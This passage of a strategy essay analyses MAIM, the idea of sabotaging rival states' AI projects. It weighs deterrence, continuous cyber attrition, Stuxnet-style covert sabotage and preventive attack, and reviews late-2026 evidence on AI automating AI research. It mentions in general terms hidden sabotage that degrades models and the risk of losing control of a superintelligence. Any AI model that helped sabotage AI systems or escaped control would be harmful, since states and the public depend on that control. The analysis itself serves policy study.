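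Hendrycks and Khoja would say that a frightened government will attack whether or not it has adopted a doctrine. That is a forecast, and in his 2026 essay Mazarr sees little sign of it so far. He writes that neither side seems to be thinking in these terms, despite the rapid pace of investment. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Most of the reports he has seen say that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, persuading governments that they must prepare to sabotage one another would create part of the danger that MAIM is supposed to manage.

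Mazarr allows that this could change if there were a single, profound threshold and one side suddenly faced strategic defeat. Governments might then consider attacks without any encouragement from strategists, and they would do better if they had already discussed thresholds and limited responses. The defenders' reply therefore succeeds to the extent that governments already have the impulse to attack. It does not justify the advice to leave AI projects exposed, because a state in a race can choose to protect them.

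### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, are too complex for greater intelligence to bring quick and predictable gains, and even a brilliant discovery has to go through testing and manufacture. He also thinks researchers will probably need methods beyond today's language models, which would make progress even more uneven. On this view, no state will ever be one step away from total dominance, so no rival will ever have to choose between attacking and submitting.

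He worries more about a series of separate harms, such as a terrorist designing a pathogen with AI or AI models causing serious damage on their own. Few of these would come from a rival great power, and bombing its data centres would not prevent them.

The plan has four parts. The United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI progress, and would cooperate against dangers both fear, such as AI-designed biological weapons. The United States would learn as much as it could about AI projects in China and elsewhere, including early signs that someone had lost control of a system. It would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Finally, and most importantly for Mazarr, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society hard to cripple, by dispersing and fortifying data centres, protecting infrastructure and preparing to operate through disruption.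 *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. Mueller was one of Mazarr's co-authors on the original RAND commentary.

Mazarr proposes resilience to restore the Cold War logic that he thinks MAIM reversed. If an attack on American AI would achieve little, and the United States kept many ways to retaliate, nobody would gain by attacking first. His proposal is therefore also a form of deterrence, but it aims to deter the saboteur instead of the state that races ahead.

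Mazarr's recommendations are not fully consistent. He suggests hiding some American AI facilities while finding out everything possible about Chinese ones. If China did the same, both governments would know less, and the reassurance he wants from better intelligence would be harder to get. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for pledges alone to be enough. To stay level, each country would also have to keep pace with the other's research, which looks much like the race MAIM is meant to slow.

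The usefulness of Mazarr's plan depends largely on whether AI progress is gradual. The plan offers little to a government that sees recursive self-improvement putting its rival too far ahead to catch. It offers even less to a government that believes its rival is about to lose control of a superintelligence, because that government would have promised not to interfere, and its own resilience might not protect it.

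## The case that they are neither: continuous operations without a threat

Both readings so far assume a decisive outcome, in which either the rival backs down or the threat fails and the government attacks. A government could instead interfere with a rival's AI research quietly and continuously, sometimes ruining a few weeks' work and sometimes stealing a model. It would not announce any condition or expect the rival to change its plans, and it would measure its success in months of delay.

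Continuous operations without a threat would not be deterrence, because the rival gets no warning and cannot avoid them by holding back. They would be preventive only in a loose sense, since the government would not expect any one operation to remove the danger. They are a small-scale form of what Schelling, in the 1960s, called brute force, which takes or destroys something whatever the opponent chooses. He distinguished it from coercion, which works by getting the opponent to choose differently.

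This reading applies to AI only by inference from two military doctrines, one American and one Israeli, neither of which concerns superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors call their proposal deterrence, so they do not defend this reading. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a similar scenario of repeated sabotage but does not recommend it.

### Persistent engagement

Until 2018 the United States mostly hoped to deter serious cyberattacks by threatening to respond, and it used its own offensive tools sparingly. The threat was not believable against operations that no president would start a war over, and its rivals kept carrying those out. In 2015 American officials discovered that hackers they believed to be Chinese had copied the records of more than 20 million people from the government's personnel office. In 2016 Russian intelligence officers stole and leaked Democratic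 Party emails.

In 2018, US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's operations in cyberspace, set out a different approach. Its *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority* proposed "persistent engagement", which means staying in constant contact with adversaries and disrupting their operations as they develop. The Defense Department's cyber strategy of the same year formally charged the command with persistent engagement and with "defending forward", according to the department's *'Persistent Engagement' Strategy Paying Dividends, Cybercom General Says*. Defending forward means disrupting hostile activity at its source, on computers abroad, even when that activity falls well short of armed conflict.

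Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, who developed much of the theory behind the doctrine and set it out in their 2022 book *Cyber Persistence Theory*, argue that deterrence does not fit cyberspace. The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* gives the core of the argument by comparing cyberspace with nuclear and conventional security. Nuclear security depends on states not acting, because any state that did would face an assured response. Conventional security depends on occasional action, in crises and wars. In cyberspace, states have an incentive to act continuously. They are always connected, and new software keeps introducing flaws, so a state that waits for its threats to work loses ground every day to states that do not wait. No single theft justifies retaliation, but years of thefts can shift the balance of power.

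These three theorists still rely on deterrence against cyberattacks destructive enough to count as war. Below that level, they think, states have come to accept a great deal of hostile activity as normal, a condition the theorists call "agreed competition". The agreement is tacit, and states learn its limits by seeing what provokes a rival. The phrase adapts "agreed battle", the strategist Herman Kahn's term for a fight in which both sides observe limits they never negotiated.

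The best-known early operation came during the American midterm elections of November 2018, when Cyber Command reportedly cut off the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that ran propaganda accounts aimed at American voters. The company would lose its connection whether or not Russia was deterred. Lawfare judged that the risk to the elections seemed to have fallen, with no apparent blowback. It was unclear whether Russia would be deterred or would come back with better methods, but Lawfare treated that as secondary and quoted Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, who had written that sometimes "you just have to stop adversaries from punching you".

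Sabotage of an AI project could work in the same way. If an intrusion set back an American company's training by a month, the company would lose that time even if it blamed a faulty chip and Washington never heard about it. It is much less clear that such an operation would stay within agreed competition. It should if judged by its physical effects, since nobody dies and no building burns. But a government that thinks its survival depends on finishing first may judge the sabotage by what it stands to lose, and decide that it exceeds the limits of that competition. The limits that states observe today grew out of years of espionage and political meddling, so they are a poor guide to how a nuclear power would react to losing a project it considered decisive.

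### The escalation worry

Healey, whose remark sums up the appeal of persistent engagement, is also one of its main critics. A former Air Force intelligence officer, he later worked on cyber policy at the White House. *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace* accepted Cyber Command's diagnosis and considered its new way of operating appropriate, but warned that the implications were profound. Healey's main concern is how adversaries will respond. They may attack less if American disruption makes attacks harder, which could calm the conflict. But if they see each intrusion as aggression and respond with their own, the conflict escalates while both sides believe they are defending themselves. Healey and Caudill (2020) expected smaller gains than advocates hoped for and a greater risk of encouraging attacks.

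They also doubted that the political leaders above Cyber Command understood how much subtlety the strategy required. That doubt applies even more to AI. An agency might spend years slowing a Chinese project without provoking a crisis, and then a president might boast about it. Beijing, which could have ignored a technical failure, would then have to respond to a public humiliation.

Another objection is that persistent engagement rests on the wrong idea of success. The political scientist Joshua Rovner thinks that cyber conflict is mostly an intelligence contest, in which states steal from, deceive and disrupt one another for decades. The introduction to *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest*, a roundtable on his argument, concludes that if he is right, victory is not achievable. If the same is true of AI, continuous interference could keep a rival's lead from growing, but it would not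 settle who built superintelligence.

### American doctrine in 2026

Persistent engagement has survived two changes of party in the White House. The Biden administration kept it in its defence cyber strategy, and in March 2026 the second Trump administration published a brief national strategy that strongly emphasises offence. In RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful* (2026), Erica Lonergan sees mostly continuity on offensive operations, apart from a proposed role for private companies. She also thinks the new strategy leaves the relation between persistent engagement and deterrence as confused as before. Its first section is presented as a plan to shape adversaries' behaviour, partly by imposing consequences on those who act against the United States, which assumes that threats can change minds. Yet much of that section is about finding and defeating adversaries. Lonergan likens this to a fait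 accompli, in which the United States acts and leaves the adversary to live with the result.

The confusion predates 2026. Cyber Command claimed in its 2018 vision that persistent operations could "influence and shape adversary behavior", so the military never fully adopted the theorists' view.

Some of the 2026 strategy is plainly deterrent. In a passage quoted by GovConWire, the White House promises not to confine its responses to cyberspace. The document also opens with a list of past successes and puts adversaries "on notice", whereas earlier administrations mostly kept quiet about their offensive abilities, according to CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*. But it does not name China, Russia, Iran or North Korea among the threats it describes, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short* criticises. Because the strategy's threat is addressed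 to no one in particular and specifies few forbidden acts, a rival government has little to comply with.

The Council on Foreign Relations also doubts that Cyber Command has the capacity for what the White House wants. The command has struggled to raise enough forces for its existing missions and now has to support a war as well. Continuous operations are at a disadvantage to deterrence here, because they need skilled people every day for as long as the rival keeps working, while a threat that works takes little effort because nobody has to carry it out.

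The American doctrine doesn't entirely escape the charge of prevention either. Lonergan describes a growing consensus in Washington for disrupting cyber threats through "preventive or pre-emptive logics". A critic of MAIM could fairly say that many small preventive acts are still preventive. But because each act is small, the victim is less likely to treat any one of them as the start of a war.

### Israel's campaign between the wars

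Israel has practised the same kind of attrition with bombs. Its "campaign between the wars" was a decade of strikes, mostly in Syria, meant to keep Iran and its allies weak without starting a full-scale conflict. *The Campaign between Wars at a Crossroads* (Shelah and Valensi, 2023) compares it with the cross-border raids that the Israeli army made in the 1950s in response to attacks by infiltrators. Moshe Dayan, then chief of staff, described the raids' purpose as "punishment and deterrence". In the later campaign, Israel did not wait for a provocation before striking. Its first targets were weapons on their way to Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran arms and funds.

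In January 2013 Israeli aircraft reportedly struck a convoy taking anti-aircraft missiles from Syria to Lebanon. Most sources count six strikes that year and two the next. The campaign later expanded, and from 2017 Israel also attacked bases of the militias that Iran was establishing in Syria. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Israeli Air Force flew 408 missions against 1,200 targets, using more than 5,500 munitions, in the five years before its commander, Amikam Norkin, stepped down in 2022. Janes had earlier reported air force figures of 955 targets in three years, an average of about 318 a year, compared with 174 in 2021.

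The campaign's architects described its aims in the Washington Institute's *The Campaign Between Wars* (2019). Gadi Eisenkot, who had just retired as chief of staff, and Gabi Siboni, a reserve colonel, wanted to delay war and deter enemies "by constantly weakening their force buildup processes". They also wanted to strengthen the legitimacy of Israel's use of force and to give the army the best possible conditions if war came. They use the word "deter", but the campaign as they describe it relies mainly on weakening the enemy, since an enemy with fewer missiles is less dangerous even if it is no more afraid.

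A related Israeli idea, "mowing the lawn", is even closer to attrition without persuasion. Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir, whom Shelah and Valensi quote, apply it to conflicts that Israel cannot resolve. They argue that force is unlikely to change how extreme armed groups behave, so Israel uses it patiently to reduce what those groups can do. At best, this deters the groups temporarily.

The campaign had some success in limiting Hezbollah's capabilities. Hezbollah wanted a large arsenal of precision missiles, but Eisenkot claimed when he left office that it had only a negligible number. Shelah and Valensi, who criticize the campaign, agree that until at least 2020 the arsenal was much smaller than Hezbollah had planned.

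### Why the strikes stayed below war

Several conditions kept these strikes from starting a war. The Syrian government was fighting for its survival and at first did not respond. Israel seldom claimed responsibility, which made it easier for its enemies not to retaliate. It mostly respected Hezbollah's two red lines by avoiding attacks inside Lebanon and the killing of Hezbollah's people in Syria. After Russian forces arrived in 2015, Israel set up a channel with Moscow to avoid accidental clashes. Eisenkot and Siboni add that planners rigorously assessed the risk of escalation before each operation.

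Luck helped too. In January 2015 an air strike in Syria killed six Hezbollah operatives and an Iranian general. Ten days later Hezbollah fired anti-tank missiles at an Israeli convoy and killed two soldiers. Its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, presented this as an exact repayment, but Hezbollah had fired between four and seven missiles, and Shelah and Valensi point out that a few more hits would probably have brought a much heavier Israeli response.

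Few of these conditions would hold between the United States and China. Neither government is too weak or too distracted to retaliate, and no outside power could run a channel between them as Russia did between Israel and Syria. Silence carries over best, at least for cyber operations, but it would not extend to air strikes on a great power's data centres, which nobody could pass off as an accident.

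The limits that kept the peace also protected Hezbollah's missile production. When Israel kept destroying missile shipments in Syria, Iran and Hezbollah moved production into Lebanon, where Israel was reluctant to strike. Attacking there would have made the campaign more effective but risked war, and Israel usually held back. Hezbollah took this restraint as evidence that Israel feared war. A country whose AI research suffered constant interference could similarly move the work to places a rival would hesitate to target, such as military networks.

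Israel's enemies also began to retaliate in kind, in what Shelah and Valensi call a "counter-campaign". From 2022 Iranian-backed militias answered Israeli strikes by attacking American bases in Syria. Aharon Haliva, then the head of Israeli military intelligence, said that year that the campaign and other Israeli measures had moved Israel from the back rows of Iran's enemies to the front. Attrition may not depend on changing the other side's mind, but this campaign helped make Iran more hostile to Israel.

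### After October 2023

Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 came from Gaza, outside the campaign's main theatre, so it does not by itself show that the strikes in Syria had failed. It is stronger evidence against mowing the lawn, because Israel had fought several short wars in Gaza to reduce Hamas's capabilities. Hezbollah began firing the next day. After almost a year of limited exchanges, Israel went to war in Lebanon in September 2024 and killed Nasrallah. In June 2025 it attacked Iran itself. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion’s Air Offensive* (2026) puts the number of fighter aircraft in the opening strikes at about 200.

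A defender of the campaign can answer that it was only supposed to postpone war and improve Israel's position when war came. Hezbollah did much less damage in 2024 than many Israelis had feared, and it would presumably have done more with the missiles it never received. It is hard to say how much the strikes in Syria contributed to this, since Israel had also spent years penetrating Hezbollah's organisation and communications.

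Shelah and Valensi warned before the Hamas attack that the campaign was making the army worse at large wars. It absorbed money and commanders' attention, and it accustomed a small part of the army to near-perfect intelligence and long preparation. In a note added that November, they wrote that the attack had shown this "all too painfully". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) likewise found, after four months of fighting in Gaza, that the army lacked the ability to win quickly against an entrenched opponent in a crowded city. Eisenkot himself, by then leading a political party, complained in March 2026 that Israel had not achieved the goals it set in Gaza and Lebanon. The Jerusalem Post, which reported his remarks, noted that Hezbollah was firing again.

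### How much delay attrition can buy

Norkin said of the Israeli campaign, "It's not 100 percent success," in an interview that Iran Times (2022) relayed. Israel could tolerate this because if one convoy in five got through, Hezbollah had some extra missiles and Israel tried again the next month. A government trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence may not be able to tolerate even one failure.

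A simple model, with invented figures, shows what constant interference can and cannot do. Suppose that an undisturbed project would take T months, that a saboteur has a probability p of succeeding in any month, and that each success destroys d months of work. On average the project will then take about

T / (1 − pd)

months. Take an 18-month project, a 10 per cent chance of success each month, and two months lost each time. The project takes 22.5 months. If better security halves the saboteur's chances, it takes 20. Interference stops the project altogether only if pd reaches 1, for instance if the saboteur succeeds every other month and destroys two months' work each time.

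Attrition also needs time. With the same 10 per cent monthly chance, the probability that a saboteur achieves nothing is about 15 per cent over 18 months and about 73 per cent over three. Continuous operations are therefore better suited to slowing the long build-up of chips, data centres and ordinary research than to stopping an intelligence recursion, which might be over before the saboteur found a way in. This matters less if a recursion takes a year or more, as Hendrycks and Khoja think it may. But a government that relied on attrition would be counting on a slow recursion, and it might need a deterrent threat or a plan of attack in reserve.

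### Stuxnet and the trouble with secrecy

Hendrycks and colleagues liken covert sabotage of AI projects to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility. The software interfered with the machines while showing their operators normal readings. Iran had to replace about a thousand centrifuges around the end of 2009, and its engineers seem to have looked for the fault in their own equipment. Security researchers discovered the software in 2010, after it had spread far beyond Natanz.

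As long as Stuxnet stayed secret, it could not deter anyone. The Iranians did not know that a foreign government was punishing or obstructing them, so they tried to fix their broken machines and had no reason to reconsider enrichment. The operation delayed enrichment, although estimates of the delay range from very little to about two years.

The discovery of Stuxnet gave Iran a reason to expect more sabotage, so a deterrent effect should have appeared then, but it is hard to find one. Iran roughly doubled its installed centrifuges over the next three years. It also built up its own cyber forces, and American prosecutors later charged Iranians with attacking US banks between 2011 and 2013. Perhaps Iran would have moved faster without Stuxnet, and one case involving a state already committed to its programme proves little about an AI company that has yet to decide whether to attempt a recursion.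 Still, the example that MAIM's proponents chose is better evidence for sabotage as attrition than as deterrence.

The MAIM paper recommends both publicity and secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to maim "must be common knowledge" for deterrence to hold. But they also recommend cyberattacks partly because some leave "few overt signs of intrusion", and they observe that training runs are unpredictable enough for sabotage to pass as bad luck. If a government announces its readiness but hides each operation well, its rivals never see it carry out the threat and may conclude that it can't. They are most likely to believe the threat after they catch some of the sabotage, but then they can also fix the vulnerability it used, so the government has to choose between demonstrating a method and keeping it usable.

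Developers who know that hidden sabotage is common, but cannot tell which failures it caused, may check everything twice and trust their own results less. This would slow their work even in months when nobody attacked them. The slowdown would come from their expectations, as in deterrence, but they would not give anything up. Hidden sabotage may also be dangerous, even though the policy behind it partly aims to prevent a loss of control. Developers who deploy a powerful AI system without knowing that a saboteur has degraded it will understand it less well than they think.

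### The lower rungs as continuous operations

Whether a rung of the MAIM ladder fits this third reading depends mostly on whether the government would continue after its rival gave up the forbidden research. If the sabotage were a threat, the government would then stop, whereas attrition would continue because it involves no demand for the rival to meet.

Espionage passes this test easily, because states spy on one another's AI companies and would keep doing so whatever those companies promised. The example ladder in the MAIM paper places the theft of a model one rung higher, with covert sabotage, but theft leaves the victim's copy intact and narrows the gap by helping the thief catch up. Theft fits the persistent-engagement idea of taking an advantage wherever one is available, and has little to do with deterring the victim or disabling its project.

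Covert sabotage could be either attrition or a threat. If Chinese agencies degraded the work of every leading American laboratory, whatever its methods, the campaign would be attrition, because no laboratory could protect itself by avoiding recursion. If they interfered only with projects that handed their research over to AI systems, and American officials recognised the pattern, the same operations would begin to work as a threat. The pattern would have to be quite regular for anyone to notice it, because many training runs fail without sabotage.

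Overt cyberattacks fit this reading least well. A government that lets its rival recognise an attack usually wants the rival to do something in response, which makes the attack a form of compellence. Israel's campaign moved towards compellence. By 2022 about half its air strikes in Syria were hitting Syrian government targets, and some temporarily closed the airports of Damascus and Aleppo. Shelah and Valensi infer that Israel wanted President Assad to put pressure on Iran, but doubt he could have done so even if he had wanted to.

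## Whether the danger is imminent: preemption and prevention

Governments rarely have to justify covert sabotage, because they rarely admit to it. A government that openly wrecked a rival's AI project would need a justification, and it would probably claim that the danger was imminent, as the law of self-defence has traditionally required. Hendrycks and Khoja already argue that any state faces imminent danger when a rival is about to gain sole control of superintelligence.

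### The *Caroline* and the UN Charter

The test of imminence comes from a dispute over an American steamer, the *Caroline*. In December 1837 it was carrying supplies to rebels against British rule in Canada, who held an island in the Niagara River. British forces crossed to the American shore at night, set the ship on fire and sent it towards the falls. At least one American died. Britain pleaded self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means" and no time to deliberate, and could use no more force than the necessity required. The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the principle but maintained that Britain had met it.

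Lawyers who apply Webster's formula strictly require the expected harm to be an armed attack that is nearly certain and close in time. Some scholars doubt that Webster meant to set a general rule, since he was complaining about a raid on a country that had attacked nobody. But the Nuremberg tribunal used his words in 1946 when it rejected the claim that Germany had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing.

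The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force between states. Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a literal reading, a state has to wait for the attack. Some lawyers point out that the article preserves an "inherent" right of self-defence, which they take to include the older right to strike first against an imminent attack. A UN panel agreed with them in 2004 and advised states that feared a more distant danger to go to the Security Council. That advice would not help much in an AI race between the United States and China, because each can veto any resolution.

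The Charter's ban on threats of force poses a problem for MAIM. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that a threat of force is unlawful whenever carrying it out would be unlawful. If bombing a data centre would break the law, so would threatening to bomb it, even if the threat worked and no attack followed. A threat of nuclear retaliation at least concerns a response to an armed attack, so Article 51 offers it some support. Milder sabotage may fall outside the ban, because lawyers disagree about whether a cyberattack that ruins a training run but causes no physical damage counts as force.

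### Israel's strike in 1967

Preemption concerns who strikes first, while prevention concerns whether to fight now or later. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller extends the idea of preventive attack to cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination against AI projects, and considers it the most relevant path from an AI race to conflict.

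The usual example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. In May Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai, demanded that UN peacekeepers leave, and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), found only three preemptive wars in more than 150 years of wars between states.

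It is doubtful that Egypt was about to attack. American intelligence thought at the time that it was not, and that Israel would win quickly whoever struck first. Menachem Begin, who had joined the Israeli cabinet just before the war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in the Sinai did not prove that an attack was coming and that Israel had decided to attack. Israel's defenders reply that Egyptian commanders had planned an offensive for late May, which President Nasser called off, and that Israel could not keep its reservists mobilised for long without crippling its economy. The point about reservists is an argument for prevention rather than preemption, since it explains why Israel preferred to fight in June instead of August.

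Israel initially told the Security Council that Egyptian forces had already moved against it, and it did not rely on a right to strike first. The Council declined to condemn Israel, but lawyers still disagree about whether this amounted to approving preemption.

Even in this disputed case, there was an army on the border, a blockade and a government publicly threatening war. A foreign intelligence service watching an American AI company would see a great deal of computing and perhaps some worrying research plans, but nothing that resembled preparation for an attack on a particular country.

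### The last window of opportunity

Long-range missiles and hidden weapons programmes convinced some lawyers that Webster's test permits force too late, because a state may be unable to stop an attack by the time it is visibly close. In *Preemptive Strategies in International Law* (2003), Michael Schmitt proposed letting a state strike during its last window of opportunity if the enemy is almost certain to attack, even if the attack could still be years away. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor might meet this standard, since Israel was unwilling to bomb the reactor once it was running, but only if Iraq would almost certainly have used the resulting weapons. The United States went further in its 2002 security strategy and contemplated striking even when the time and place of an enemy attack were uncertain.

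Critics object that each state would decide for itself when its last chance to act had come. When a rival is growing stronger, there is always a best time to attack, and a frightened government can easily mistake it for the last chance. The standard could also justify attacks by both sides at once. Suppose it allows China to bomb an American data centre in March because the building will be too well protected by April. If American officials learn of the plan, they have good evidence of an imminent Chinese attack, so they can claim a right to strike first even under Webster's stricter test.

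Schmitt's standard fits the timing of an AI race well, because a finished superintelligence could presumably protect itself from sabotage. The requirement of near certainty is much harder to meet, because Chinese leaders would have to be almost sure that the United States would use superintelligence to attack them, even though American leaders might not have decided what to do with it. A loss of control could endanger China without any American decision to attack, but the absence of that decision also makes it hard to describe as an armed attack by the United States.

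### Why a shift in power tempts states to strike

Whatever the law permits, a state that expects to grow weaker has a reason to fight early. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when they could divide what they are fighting over and avoid the losses of war. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A rising state would promise to be generous later if its rival left it alone now, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that several apparently different causes of war share this structure, and that large, rapid shifts in power make bargains fail.

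A case with two periods shows how this works. Two states divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and they value both years equally. They can bargain each year or fight, and the winner of a war this year takes both prizes. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning now, but its chance will fall to 0.1 next year. A war costs it c. If it fights now, it can expect

0.7 × 2 − c = 1.4 − c

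If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year the rising state will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting at that point, which is 0.1 − c. The best peace is therefore worth

1 + 0.1 − c = 1.1 − c

The declining state fights. If its chance of winning were going to fall only to 0.5, the best peace would be worth 1.5 − c, and it would wait. In general, if p₁ is its chance of winning now and p₂ is its chance next year, it fights when 2p₁ > 1 + p₂.

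| Chance of winning now | Chance next year | War now | Best peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.4 − c | 1.1 − c | War |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 − c | 1.5 − c | Peace |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 − c | 1.5 − c | War |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 − c | 1.1 − c | Peace |

A state whose chance of winning a war falls from 0.9 to 0.5 loses as much as one whose chance falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but only the stronger state fights, because it would probably win everything if it went to war now. In an AI race, the stronger state might be a country that has built AGI and expects its rival to catch up. Most of the debate about MAIM concerns the laggard. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examined three scenarios and found war unlikely in absolute terms, but found a preventive attack aimed at preserving a monopoly on AGI more likely than one aimed at preventing it.

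The cost of war, c, cancels out of these comparisons only when it is small. Suppose c is greater than 0.1 in the case where the chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.1. The declining state would then rather surrender next year's prize than fight for it, so peace is worth 1, and war now is better only if c is below 0.4. The value of c would be far higher than that for a nuclear war but might be very low for a cyberattack. In the model, nuclear powers therefore have a reason to consider sabotage and a strong reason to avoid anything that might escalate.

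Fearon doubts that AI would make a nuclear power's position collapse in this way. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces or build a perfect defence against them. The rival could use decoys, move its launchers around and keep submarines at sea, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. However rich and well armed the attacker became, it could not safely invade a country that could still retaliate. Mueller cautions that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent could still attack.

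### If an attack only delays the rival

In the model, the winner of a war gets everything, but an attack on an AI project only destroys machines or some months of work, and the rival can start again.

Suppose a successful attack postpones the fall from 0.7 to 0.1 by one year. The attacker keeps its stronger bargaining position for that year, so the attack is worth 0.6 minus whatever the attacker loses by attacking. If only half of such attacks succeed, the expected gain is 0.3 minus those losses. When the year ends, the attacker faces the same choice again, probably against a better-protected project and an angrier government. Repeated attacks may still be worthwhile if the losses are small, but none of them removes the reason to attack. A state considering open war to gain one year's delay would need its losses from the war to be very small.

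Delay is more useful if governments use it to change the situation, for example if the attacker catches up or the two states agree on inspections. In the original case, an enforceable promise to leave the declining state 0.4 of next year's prize would make peace worth 1.4 to that state, which is better than war at any cost above zero. The rising state could easily make that promise, but it is hard to find an arrangement that it could not abandon once it was ahead, and the attack itself may make such an arrangement harder to negotiate.

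### Days or years

David Abecassis of MIRI fears a recursion lasting days to weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. The longer period helps their argument that MAIM is practical but weakens their claim that the danger is imminent, because Webster's test rules out force while a state still has a choice of means. If Beijing had a year between the start of an American recursion and a finished superintelligence, it could first protest, demand inspections or threaten sanctions.

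If Abecassis is right, the danger is close as soon as the recursion begins, but Beijing may not have time to discover it, agree on a response and carry it out. To be safe, Beijing would have to attack while American researchers were still directing the work, and that attack would plainly be preventive. A faster recursion makes the danger more imminent once it starts, but it also pushes a cautious rival to attack earlier.

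Preemption in the strict sense is possible only if a recursion is slow enough to catch but too fast for anything except force to stop it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja do not settle how fast they expect a recursion to be. Elsewhere in the same essay, they write that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" it begins AI research at machine speed.

Economic models do not settle the question either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and finds that growth becomes explosive within six years. This result concerns the whole economy, and a dangerous military system could arrive well before then, but it illustrates that automating research is a separate event from transforming the world.

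### How near recursion looks in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models were leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures. That same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously* (2026) reported that leading laboratories considered autonomous self-improvement near.

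In November, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, provided outside evidence. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to confidential research and unreleased models. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, they found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and they attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. They saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

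The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported that employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The models were improving only about twice as fast as before, so either the employees exaggerated or much of the extra work did little to advance the models.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI published on 18 November about its own AI agents. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight hours. Some of the rise may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. The agents handled 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs but only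 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas they identified in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some said they worked out ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with the company's coding assistant.

None of this amounts to a recursion as Hendrycks and his co-authors define it, because people still direct the research. But full autonomy may be the wrong thing to watch for. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR. In simplified notation, the basic condition is

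a + bk > 1

In this model, a is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of better ones, k is how much better algorithms raise AI capability, and b is how much greater capability speeds up discovery. Each is the percentage change that follows from a 1 per cent change. With invented values of 0.4 for a, 0.8 for b and 0.5 for k, the total, a + bk, is 0.8 and progress slows down. If b doubles, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates.

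The economists estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They put the actual figure at around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. This is compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, since AI can greatly speed up research while progress still depends on growing supplies of computing power. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear, because adding agents and computing power also increases waste and repetition.

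A company could therefore satisfy the 15 per cent condition with people still in charge, or automate everything and then run short of computing power or data. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets much better at AI research but not at much else. A rival that attacked as soon as humans left the process might strike a project that was about to stall, or let a more dangerous one continue because people were still in charge of it.

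Based on the evidence from late 2026, an attack on an American laboratory to stop a recursion would be preventive. The recursion had not begun, any armed attack that might follow from it was even further off, and governments had time to try other measures. This could change within a year or two if OpenAI meets its target, but a foreign government might struggle to tell when it had. Even METR, which had the company's cooperation and nearly three months, produced an uncertain estimate of how much AI had contributed.

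## Whether a threat the rival can avoid by restraint is deterrence

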